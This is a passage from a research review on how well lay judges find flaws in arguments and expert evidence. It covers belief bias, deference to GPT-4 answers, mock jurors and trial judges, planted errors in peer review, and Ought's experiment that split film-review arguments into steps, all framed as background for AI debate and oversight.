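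The third and sixth arguments are both circular, but the circularity is much harder to spot in the sixth, which repeats itself in longer and more technical words.

The naming scores probably understate how many students could locate a flaw. It is not obvious which of the five labels fits the mirror argument, so a student might see that nobody had tested criticism and still choose the wrong label. Naming flaws also correlated more strongly with verbal intelligence (0.52) than judging plausibility did (0.34). The test is too unreliable to select individual judges, because the consistency of students' results across the weak arguments was only 0.54, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

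Münchow and colleagues also found that students spent longer on the weak arguments they caught than on those they missed. The Finnish volunteers, by contrast, were slower when they were wrong. Perhaps people can spot an obvious fallacy about cats without deliberate checking, but need to check deliberately to spot a weak inference in a scientific text.

### What the readers already knew

Most of these arguments were about subjects that the readers knew something about, so a test of structure can become a test of knowledge. For example, one Finnish item argues that it is better not to vaccinate children because vaccines cause serious illnesses, and it was classed as a fallacy. Another argues that it is good to vaccinate them because vaccines protect against serious illnesses, and it was classed as reasonable. The two have the same structure and differ only in whether the reason is true. Readers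 therefore need to know something about vaccines to tell which is the fallacy, and those who know that vaccines are safe will get both right without examining the reasoning.

The two texts in the German test suggest that readers miss more weak arguments when the subject is less familiar. By the same formula, an average student would spot about 72% of the weak arguments about smoking but only 48% of those about the theory of self-attention. The same student would accept 80% of the plausible arguments in the smoking text and 84% in the other. Each text had only five weak arguments, so the particular sentences may explain some of the gap. Even the harder text was about social psychology, which is close to what most of these students were studying. None of these experiments gave readers an argument in a field where they could not judge any of the claims.

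## How far do people's own beliefs distort their judgement of an argument's logic?

People are much more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and it persists even when people are clearly told to judge only the logic. A judge with no opinion on a specialist subject starts without that bias, but can pick up an opinion from the first thing they hear about it, including an AI system's own answer.

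### Valid but unbelievable, invalid but believable

These two arguments have the same premises:

1. No addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore some cigarettes are not addictive.
2. No addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The first argument is valid, although few people believe its conclusion. If nothing addictive is cheap, then cheap cigarettes can't be addictive. The second argument has a true conclusion but is invalid. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could still be true, but the conclusion would be false.

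In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested students on arguments like these. They usually hid the premises in a passage of about 80 words on a topic such as smoking or police dogs. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion followed. The table gives the share who said it did.

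| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the students accepted the invalid but believable arguments twice as often as the valid but unbelievable ones. The instructions for the third experiment stated twice that "yes" was the right answer only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Two-thirds of the students still accepted the invalid believable arguments, so they probably hadn't just misunderstood the task.

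The students' explanations suggest that paying attention to the premises helps people accept a valid argument they find unbelievable, but doesn't help them reject an invalid one they find believable. In the second experiment, 25 students mentioned both premises when they discussed the valid but unbelievable argument, and 24 of them accepted it. Only 5 of the other 23 did. But of the 17 who mentioned both premises of the invalid believable argument, 13 wrongly accepted it. The students may have thought of some of these explanations after deciding, to justify their answers.

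Evans and colleagues offered two main explanations for the errors on invalid arguments. People may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion, or they may see that the premises allow the conclusion and mistake this for proof. Either way, a judge would tend to overlook a missing step in an argument whose conclusion sounds true.

### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold?

The acceptance rates seem to show that people reason worse about conclusions they believe. In the first experiment, students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, their acceptance rate was 38 percentage points higher for valid arguments than for invalid ones.

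Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Psychological Review*, disputed this interpretation. They used signal detection theory to separate how well people can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones and how willing they are to answer "valid". In this theory, each argument seems strong to some degree, and valid arguments seem stronger on average. A person says "valid" whenever an argument's apparent strength exceeds some threshold.

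Dube, Rotello and Heit concluded that a believable conclusion lowers people's threshold for accepting an argument as valid, without reducing their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. For example, if valid arguments seem one standard deviation stronger than invalid ones, a person with a strict threshold might accept 50% of the valid arguments and 16% of the invalid ones, a gap of 34 points. If the threshold drops by two standard deviations, the person accepts 98% and 84%, and the gap shrinks to 14 points, even though the person is just as good at telling the arguments apart.

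Critics reanalysed Dube, Rotello and Heit's data with a rival model, found that it fitted somewhat better, and concluded that belief does more than shift people's threshold for calling an argument valid. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, then combined 22 studies with 993 participants, who rated their confidence in each judgement on a six-point scale. The estimate of how well participants told valid from invalid arguments was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, practically no difference. This supports Dube, Rotello and Heit's view that, for the average person, belief only shifts the threshold. However, belief did affect accuracy in some studies, mainly among people of higher cognitive ability who had plenty of time.

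The percentages from Evans and colleagues fit this account less well. Those from the second experiment imply a separation of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. But the percentages pool many people's answers, and Trippas and colleagues showed that pooling can distort such estimates.

Equal separation also doesn't prove that the threshold moved, and Trippas and colleagues point out that their model can't determine whether it did. People would give the same answers if the threshold stayed put and a believable conclusion made every argument, valid or invalid, seem stronger. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes considered both explanations in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019) and argued that the threshold moves.

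The dispute matters less to someone who has to accept or reject a single argument. A judge who can tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but has a low threshold for accepting believable conclusions, will still accept most bad arguments for them. Comparing arguments may help, because a person who must choose one of two doesn't need a threshold. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people saw two syllogisms together and had to say which was valid, and their answers showed no evidence of belief bias. A judge in an AI debate also compares two arguments, but they support opposing answers, and the judge may already find one answer more believable. Some debate experiments sort judges by prior belief for this reason.

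### Arguments about politics

Syllogisms are unlike most arguments people meet. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, used short arguments about abortion, gun control, climate change and other political topics in three experiments published in *Cognition*. They varied the quality of the arguments by changing how well the information supported the claim, according to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025). Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

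Participants rated their belief in each claim and the quality of an argument for it. They rated good arguments above bad ones, but belief affected their ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, which made no apparent difference.

The third experiment included arguments with inconsistent evidence, some of it for the claim and some against. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants gave a higher rating to the version that matched their own political leaning. They also rated the inconsistent arguments above appeals to authority, which surprised Deans-Browne. Perhaps some participants saw the opposing evidence as a fair-minded concession.

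In a follow-up study, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans to rate, from 1 to 6, how well the evidence in arguments supported the conclusion (*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*). Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Each extra point of belief, on a seven-point scale, added 0.20 points to the rating. Ratings therefore differed by 1.2 points between the firmest disbelief and the firmest belief, nearly twice the difference between good and inconsistent arguments.

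That comparison is between people at opposite extremes. By the same figures, two readers would have to be more than three points apart on the belief scale for that difference to matter more than the argument's quality. The ratio would also change if the bad arguments were better or worse. So the results show that belief can matter a great deal when people are supposed to consider only the evidence in front of them, but not that it always matters more than quality. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency among 840 British adults, who rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

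The cause of this distortion is less clear. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues suspected that an argument people agree with reminds them of other supporting facts, which they then credit to the argument. If so, people should often misremember those facts as part of the text, but a surprise memory test showed no consistent pattern of such errors.

### Judges with no opinion

A judge who knows nothing about metal fatigue probably has no strong views on it either. That should make them less inclined to favour one conclusion, but not better at seeing whether the evidence supports it. In the follow-up study, belief had no detectable effect on the gap between the ratings of good and inconsistent arguments, so there was no sign that people in the middle of the belief scale were better at telling them apart than people at either end.

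People with weaker beliefs about a topic may even be worse at telling good arguments from bad. Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, analysed an earlier set of ratings in two ways. A linear model again showed no connection between belief and this ability. A signal-detection analysis, which reduced each rating to one of two categories, showed that the ability rose with the strength of participants' beliefs. The researchers left open which analysis was right. People with strong opinions on a topic may also know more about it, which could explain the second result.

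Logic is hard to judge even when belief plays no part. Trippas and colleagues gave online participants abstract syllogisms, whose conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable. When participants chose between two syllogisms, one of them valid, they picked the valid one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four to choose from, they picked the valid one about 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

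People without an opinion may also rely on whether a claim sounds plausible, as von der Mühlen's first-year students often did when they judged by intuition. *Mere plausibility enhances comprehension* (Abendroth and Richter, 2020) tested how easily a reader's sense of plausibility can change. The topic was whether surgeons could use spider silk to repair torn nerves. Students in a pilot study knew almost nothing about it, and the 54 students in the main analysis had no strong view.

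Each student first watched one of two videos, both less than eight minutes long. The videos gave the same background facts but differed in seven general statements. For example, one described the properties of spider silk as highly useful for medicine, and the other described them as not useful. Each video ended with the claim that respected research institutes had settled the question in favour of its position, but didn't present the institutes' evidence. The students then read one text for the medical use of spider silk and one against it, and judged sentences that restated the texts or followed from them.

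| | Watched the video in favour | Watched the video against |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the text in favour judged plausible | 81% | 69% |
| Sentences from the text against judged plausible | 71% | 80% |
| Comprehension questions on the text in favour answered correctly | 83% | 82% |
| Comprehension questions on the text against answered correctly | 76% | 86% |

So a few unsupported statements were enough to change which text seemed plausible. Students who had watched the favourable video also understood the opposing text less well, but there was no such effect for the other text. People who misunderstand what an argument implies are poorly placed to check its steps. However, neither text contained deliberate flaws, so Abendroth and Richter did not measure whether an early opinion makes people miss flaws. It was also reasonable for the students to give some weight to a video that cited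 research institutes, since they had little other information.

### When the AI system supplies the first opinion

Someone who checks an AI system's work often sees its answer before examining the reasons. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 106 freelancers in the UK. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, the subjects of the CELS dataset.

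Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read a long answer from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and revised their probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, they gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

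GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants without the list were right on 74%, and those with it on 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So on average, people who researched every question for 20 minutes did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without reading it.

Participants' research did not reliably expose GPT-4's mistakes. It made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing against the answer, and one wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But their searches, like the weak safety test on the food additive, were often unlikely to reveal a mistake. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards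 the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The experiment can't show how much of the rise this bias explains, because every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research. The same websites might have misled people who had never seen the answer. It is also reasonable to start by trusting an adviser that is usually right. Participants had to judge the answer rather than locate a flaw, so some may have noticed a weak step and still accepted the answer.

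The same habit of deference may explain part of an earlier result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who could question a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone, and suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered wrongly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise accept the chatbot's. This strategy can outperform the person or the chatbot alone because each knows some things the other doesn't, but it catches no mistakes on questions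 the person couldn't have answered unaided.

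## Can jurors and trial judges find flaws in expert evidence?

Jurors in simulated trials often give a study less weight when it has no comparison group, but they respond much less to subtler flaws. Trial judges have done no better. Cross-examination helps jurors notice some flaws, but testimony from opposing experts has sometimes only made them distrust the experts on both sides.

### What US courts ask of judges and juries

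From 1923 many US judges admitted scientific evidence only if scientists in the relevant field generally accepted it. A judge could apply this test without following the science. The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) (summarised in Austin, 2013, *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug the mothers had taken. The lower courts had ruled against them because their eight experts' methods were not generally accepted.

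The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether expert evidence is relevant and reliable. It suggested that they ask whether a test could show the theory to be false, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether the field accepts it. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) explains that the Court used "reliable" to mean what scientists call "valid".

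*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) was decided on a structural flaw in the expert evidence. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his illness partly on PCBs, chemicals once common in electrical equipment. His experts cited experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after injections of massive doses. Joiner was an adult, his exposure had been far smaller, and he had a different kind of cancer. The Court said that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. A lay reader can see the differences between Joiner and the mice, but judging whether they make the gap too wide takes some knowledge of toxicology.

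Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required the side that calls an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not reflects a reliable application of reliable methods to the facts of the case. The drafting committee explained that jurors may lack the knowledge to tell when an expert's conclusion goes further than the methods support. It therefore left that task to judges, although most of them have no scientific training either.

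If a judge admits weak evidence, the jury has to assess it. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to keep it from misleading jurors.

### A missing control group, a confound and a biased interviewer

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, tested 248 adults who were eligible for jury service. They read about a lawsuit over a hostile work environment, in which the plaintiff's expert described a study of how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour towards women. In the sound version, the researchers randomly chose which men saw sexualised advertisements and which saw ordinary ones. A woman who did not know what each man had seen then interviewed him. Other participants read about a study with one of three flaws:

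- Missing control group: every man saw sexualised advertisements, so there was no way to know how the men would have behaved otherwise.
- Confound: one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements, and another interviewed the rest. Any difference in behaviour might have been a reaction to the interviewer.
- Experimenter bias: the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have changed how she treated him.

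Only the missing control group lowered participants' ratings of the evidence and of the expert's credibility. Verdicts did not differ reliably between the four versions.

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found much the same with 223 Californians and the criminal trial of a man accused of sexually touching his ten-year-old stepdaughter. A psychologist testified for the defence that suggestive questions can distort children's memories, and described an experiment in which 200 children had a medical check-up and then answered questions about it. After giving their verdicts and ratings, participants answered two-option questions about how the researchers had run the experiment.

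| Version of the experiment | Participants who knew this fact | Average rating of the evidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: half the children got neutral questions and half got misleading ones | not applicable | 4.85 |
| Missing control group: all the children got misleading questions | 93% | 3.77 |
| Confound: the neutral questions were about central events and the misleading ones about minor details | 86% | 4.28 |
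| Experimenter bias: the interviewer knew what result the researchers expected | 90% | 4.32 |

Nearly all the participants had taken in the fact that made the study flawed, but many seem not to have known the principle that makes it a flaw, for example that interviewers who expect a result can unintentionally produce it.

Only the missing control group had a statistically reliable effect on ratings. Ratings also fell for the other two flaws, by about half as much, but fewer than 60 people read each flawed version, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a slight sensitivity to these flaws.

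A missing control group may be easier to recognise than a confound because it raises the everyday question "Compared with what?" A confounded study already has a comparison, so it looks complete. The reader has to check whether the groups differ in a second way and work out how that difference could have produced the result. McAuliff and Duckworth suggest that understanding confounds and experimenter bias takes more knowledge of research methods.

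Jurors can overlook even a missing comparison, as German students often did in the cigarette experiment. In an earlier mock trial that McAuliff and Duckworth describe, only jurors who enjoy demanding thought gave lower ratings when the control group was missing.

It is less clear whether the verdicts should have changed, because the psychologist's experiment was only one part of a 16-page trial summary and the child's testimony was the same in every version. A juror could reasonably think less of the experiment and still reach the same verdict. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues found a similar pattern in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026). They gave fictitious criminal cases to four groups of about 90 people, and everyone in two of the groups had a doctorate. Each case came with a summary of memory research that favoured the suspect.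 All four groups trusted the research more if it had about 1,000 participants instead of about 10, but this did not affect how guilty they thought the suspect was. Only the people with doctorates gave more credit to replications and meta-analyses than to single studies.

### How trial judges did

In 2000 Kovera and McAuliff gave Florida state judges a description of expert evidence in a hostile workplace case. The evidence had the same three flaws. The judges said whether they would admit it and why. The admission rates below come from McAuliff and Duckworth's account of the experiment, and the judges' reasons come from Austin's account.

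| Version of the study | Judges who would admit it | Judges who gave the flaw as a reason to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17% | not applicable |
| Missing control group | 11% | 8% |
| Confound | 17% | 13% |
| Experimenter bias | 24% | 9% |

The judges rejected the sound study 83% of the time and the flawed studies between 76% and 89% of the time, and these differences were not statistically reliable. Few judges could say what was wrong with the flawed studies. If the researchers had tested only flawed studies, the rejection rates would have made the judges seem very good at finding flaws. Judges with some scientific training did better, and rated the sound research as more admissible than the flawed research.

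Judges can also be too lenient. In a 2019 experiment by Chorn and Kovera, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, 111 judges considered a psychologist's intelligence testing of someone involved in a lawsuit. They admitted the evidence at high rates, regardless of whether the test gave consistent results or whether the psychologist had known what score to expect. So judges were strict about one kind of evidence and lenient about another, but they did not separate good from bad in either case.

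A national survey of state trial judges suggests one reason. According to Austin, 91% thought judges should screen scientific evidence, but only 52% felt their education had prepared them to do so. Most understood peer review (71%) and general acceptance (81%), but only 4% understood error rates and 6% understood falsifiability, the idea that it must be possible to prove a scientific theory wrong. (McAuliff and Duckworth give the last figure as 5%.) Judges therefore understood the criteria about what other scientists think of the work far better than those about how well the evidence tests the claim.

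After *Daubert*, federal judges reported admitting less expert evidence. In a 1991 survey, 75% said they had admitted the expert testimony in their most recent civil trial, compared with 59% in 1998. When they excluded evidence, it was usually because it was irrelevant, the expert was unqualified, or the testimony would not help the jury. They mentioned falsifiability or error rates in fewer than 2% of cases. Judges may have become stricter without becoming better at recognising bad science.

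### Expert reviewers also miss most planted errors

Scientists who review papers for journals know the field and look for flaws as part of their job. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They inserted errors into three papers, including nine major ones in each, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) in the first paper and 3.0 in the last. They most often reported biased randomisation, which means that patients were not assigned to treatments purely by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

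In an earlier experiment in 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Schroter and colleagues' short training courses for reviewers had only a slight effect, and a Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. The reviewers also had a harder task than the mock jurors, who read a short description of one study with at most one planted flaw. Even so, if specialists report less than a third of the serious errors in a paper, a non-expert who finds nothing wrong with a long technical argument has learned very little about whether it is sound.

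### Better judgement or more distrust?

Trials, like AI debates, rely on an opponent to point out what the judge or jury would miss. The opponent's criticism can make jurors better at telling good evidence from bad (sensitisation), or it can make them trust all the evidence less, whatever its quality (general scepticism).

Suppose jurors who hear no criticism rate a sound study and a flawed one at 5 out of 7. If criticism sensitises them to flaws, they might still rate the sound study at 5 but lower the flawed one to 3. If it only makes them more sceptical in general, they might rate both at 3. Researchers who test only the flawed study will see the same fall in either case, so they need to include a sound study to tell the two effects apart.

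In a 2008 study by Levett and Kovera, mock jurors read about a trial in which a defence expert presented either a sound study or a flawed one. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version criticised the study's methods. Jurors who read any opposing testimony voted guilty more often, whether or not the defence expert's study was sound. In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera attributes this to two rules of thumb: that experts are hired guns, and that if experts disagree, science has not settled the question.

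These rules are somewhat reasonable, because a juror who cannot tell which of two experts is right has some reason to trust both less. But trusting both less means discounting good evidence along with bad, and it lets a party weaken a sound argument by paying someone to dispute it. There was also some sign of sensitisation, as jurors who read the criticism of the methods rated a study without a control group somewhat lower than a sound one, though the difference was only marginally significant.

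Experiments on whether cross-examination helps jurors find flaws in expert evidence have had mixed results, according to Kovera's article *Making Science Clear in Court* (Association for Psychological Science). In a 2015 experiment, Austin and Kovera found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise that a missing control group was a problem. In other experiments, cross-examination did not help them recognise that a study had failed to measure what it was meant to measure, or that a psychological test gave inconsistent results.

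In the second part of Chorn and Kovera's work, 192 mock jurors watched a trial about the intelligence testing. Under informed cross-examination, the psychologist admitted that her results could be invalid because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. Jurors who heard this admission were still no better at evaluating the test. It also made no difference whether a lawyer or the judge asked the questions.

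Jurors may need to see how a flaw undermines the conclusion, as well as hear that it exists. The article describes an experiment by Jones and Kovera (2015) in which an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and explain why they invalidated its conclusion. The demonstration helped jurors tell good evidence from bad. But the psychologist in the intelligence case had also connected the flaw to her own test, so an explicit explanation isn't always enough.

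Rebuttals can greatly change how jurors vote, but this does not show that jurors have become more discerning. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Mitchell and Garrett asked 1,716 adults to judge a robbery case. Without fingerprint evidence, 24% voted to convict. When a prosecution expert testified about fingerprints and no one rebutted the testimony, 76% did. This fell to 58% when an opposing expert criticised fingerprint analysis in general as subjective, to 38% when the opposing expert had examined the prints and found them too poor to support a conclusion, and to 32% when the opposing expert said that the prints could not be the defendant's.

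The criticism of the method had the smallest effect, and the largest came from a flat contradiction, which is another expert claim that jurors cannot check. The prosecution's evidence was equally good in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether the rebuttals made jurors better at telling strong evidence from weak or just more sceptical. The same rebuttals might have been nearly as effective against a correct fingerprint match.

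An opponent also has to recognise the flaw before pointing it out, and lawyers often don't. When Kovera and colleagues showed lawyers the hostile workplace evidence, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it, whether or not the study was sound. Most said they did this routinely with unfavourable experts, so the objection alone doesn't help a judge tell a sound study from a flawed one. According to Austin, only 5% of those who would object gave the study's validity as a reason, and only half of these named the right flaw.

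### What happens when jurors deliberate

Most of these experiments tested people one at a time, but real jurors talk before they decide, so a juror who has seen a flaw can explain it to the others. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested the effect of deliberation with 192 students in 32 juries of six. In the case they heard, the plaintiff said that PCBs at work had given him cancer. One side's expert presented a strong study on rats, and the other side's expert presented a weak one that had no control group, gave the rats PCBs in a less realistic way, and had not passed peer review. Salerno and colleagues varied which side had the strong study, and counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with that study.

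All the juries heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials and fees. Half also heard a cross-examination about the flaws in the weak study. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

| What the jury heard | Expert | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and fees only | Strong study | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Credentials and fees only | Weak study | 4.88 | 4.36 |
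| Flaws in the weak study as well | Strong study | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Flaws in the weak study as well | Weak study | 4.45 | 3.52 |

Students who had heard about the flaws still found the two experts about equally credible before they deliberated. Afterwards they trusted the strong expert more and the weak one less, which is sensitisation and not general scepticism. In Salerno and colleagues' statistical analysis, deliberation also reliably improved these students' individual verdicts. Among students who had heard only about credentials and fees, the verdicts of those who dislike demanding thought tended to get worse. The evidence on verdicts is less clear than that on credibility, because average verdict accuracy rose by about the same amount in both conditions.

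The test favoured the students because the weak study had the flaw that lay people recognise most easily, and nobody attacked the methods of the strong one. An opponent trying to win would have looked for faults in the strong study too, or invented some. Without that, students could have worked out which expert to distrust just by noticing who faced the extra questions.

Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict within the half hour they had. Juries were more likely to reach it if the members who supported it spent more of their time on the experts' pay and credentials, and less on the research. Salerno and colleagues had given the two experts similar pay and credentials, so these points gave no reason to prefer either. Some jurors apparently persuaded others of the accurate verdict with irrelevant points.

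### How far mock trials resemble real ones

Researchers rarely know the right verdict in a real trial, and they cannot put flaws into real evidence. Simulated trials solve both problems, but the participants' decisions affect no real case. Many participants read a short summary alone instead of sitting through days of testimony. Real jurors might pay closer attention, or they might be more tired and confused. Wiechert and colleagues warn that for such reasons their results are not direct evidence about how jurors behave.

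Using students as mock jurors may matter less than it seems to. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, a more recent mock-jury study, cites a review that found negligible differences between students and other adults. It also cites research in which at most 15% of jurors changed their minds during deliberation, which would make experiments without deliberation more informative. The results from Salerno and colleagues' juries suggest that whether deliberation changes jurors' minds depends on what they have heard.

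Other limits matter more for judging how well people find structural flaws. Kovera and her collaborators ran many of the key experiments, nearly all of them with psychological evidence. Each experiment typically used a single example of a flaw, and a different confound might have been much easier to see. The mock jurors rated the quality of the evidence but did not have to say what was wrong with it, so a low rating shows only that they sensed a problem.

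Austin cites a 2009 experiment by Schweitzer and Saks in which mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence when it was part of a trial than when they read it outside one. They may have assumed that a judge had already checked it. If so, screening by judges who cannot recognise flaws could make jurors more likely to accept the flawed evidence those judges admit.

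## Can people check an argument one step at a time?

People can catch some bad arguments when each person judges a single step, but they often accept a step whose evidence is incomplete. The most direct test is Ought's film-review experiment, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Students checking short mathematical proofs also miss gaps, even when they can see every line.

### How Ought divided up an argument

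Each argument was about one of Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert, meaning someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with a claim tree, in which several subclaims supported the main claim, or root claim, and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations, such as a sentence showing that the first expert had taken a phrase out of context.

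The judges had not read the review. Those who judged the top step had to assume the subclaims were true and estimate, from 0% to 100%, how likely the root claim was to be true. This instruction guards against readers' habit of disputing an argument's premises instead of its reasoning. Each of the other judges estimated how likely one subclaim was to be true after seeing its quotations and rebuttals.

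The experts' advantage was that they had read the whole film review, perhaps 5,000 characters, while a judge saw a few hundred. Understanding a film review takes no special training, so the experiment imitates an expert who has more information than the judge, but not one who uses concepts the judge has never learned.

### From single judgements to a verdict

At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed, so Ought needed a rule for combining their judgements. The rule had two adjustable settings, a percentile and a threshold. The percentile set which value represented the group. The 50th percentile is the middle of the judgements, and the 1st is almost the lowest. A step counted as valid if this value exceeded the threshold. Under a weakest-link rule, the root claim counted as true only if every step was valid.

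An invented tree shows how much the result depends on the settings. Suppose the claim about gender relations rests on two subclaims: that the heroine makes her own decisions, and that the film mocks her husband's old-fashioned views. Four people judge each of the three steps. When a percentile falls between two judgements, the rule interpolates, so the 25th percentile in the first row lies three-quarters of the way from 20 to 65.

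| Step | Judgements (%) | 1st percentile | 25th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims to root claim | 20, 65, 80, 90 | 21.4 | 53.8 | 72.5 |
| Quotations to first subclaim | 70, 75, 85, 95 | 70.2 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| Quotations to second subclaim | 60, 70, 85, 90 | 60.3 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Threshold | | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Verdict on the root claim | | False | True | False |

Ought reported the three pairs of settings. Under the first, one sceptic who answered 20% is enough to reject the claim. The second gives that person less weight and accepts the claim. The third rejects it, because the middle of the group is only fairly confident and the threshold is strict.

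The weakest-link rule suits an argument in which every step is necessary. It is too harsh on an argument where either of two subclaims would be enough on its own. It also works against long arguments, because each extra step gives the judges another chance to reject something sound.

### How well the method worked

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgements. Of these, 1,552 were on the full two-level trees, which averaged 4.2 steps. The rest were on simpler versions that showed either the root claim alone or the root claim supported directly by quotations.

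People who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they guessed right on 20 of 51 claims. Any success with the trees therefore came from the arguments, not the judges' prior beliefs.

The table shows the results for the two-level trees. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

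| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the first settings, the method accepted eleven claims, ten of which were true. This is encouraging for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%, so they might do worse on new arguments. The accuracy in the last row is barely better than the 0.51 an overseer would get by rejecting every claim without reading the arguments.

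The best settings depend on the most doubtful judge, because one very low answer could be enough to reject a tree with about 32 judgements. Judges were too trusting on average. For most steps their mean answer was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false, so a majority vote would have let many bad steps through. Judges agreed unanimously that some true claims were true, but never that a false claim was false.

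The drawback of listening to the doubters is that the method also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. If every step was equally likely to fail, independently of the others, then judges rejected about 19% of the steps in the arguments for these claims. At that rate, a 20-step argument for a true claim would pass less than 2% of the time.

But some of those rejections were probably good judgements. Ought examined the errors under the third row's settings, where judges rejected 12 true claims. In eight cases, mistakes by the expert who built the argument contributed. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, a review might show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, without any one sentence that says so. A judge who rejects a poor argument for a true claim has judged the argument correctly, but this counts as an error because the experiment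 scores only the verdict on the claim.

### Evidence that is missing

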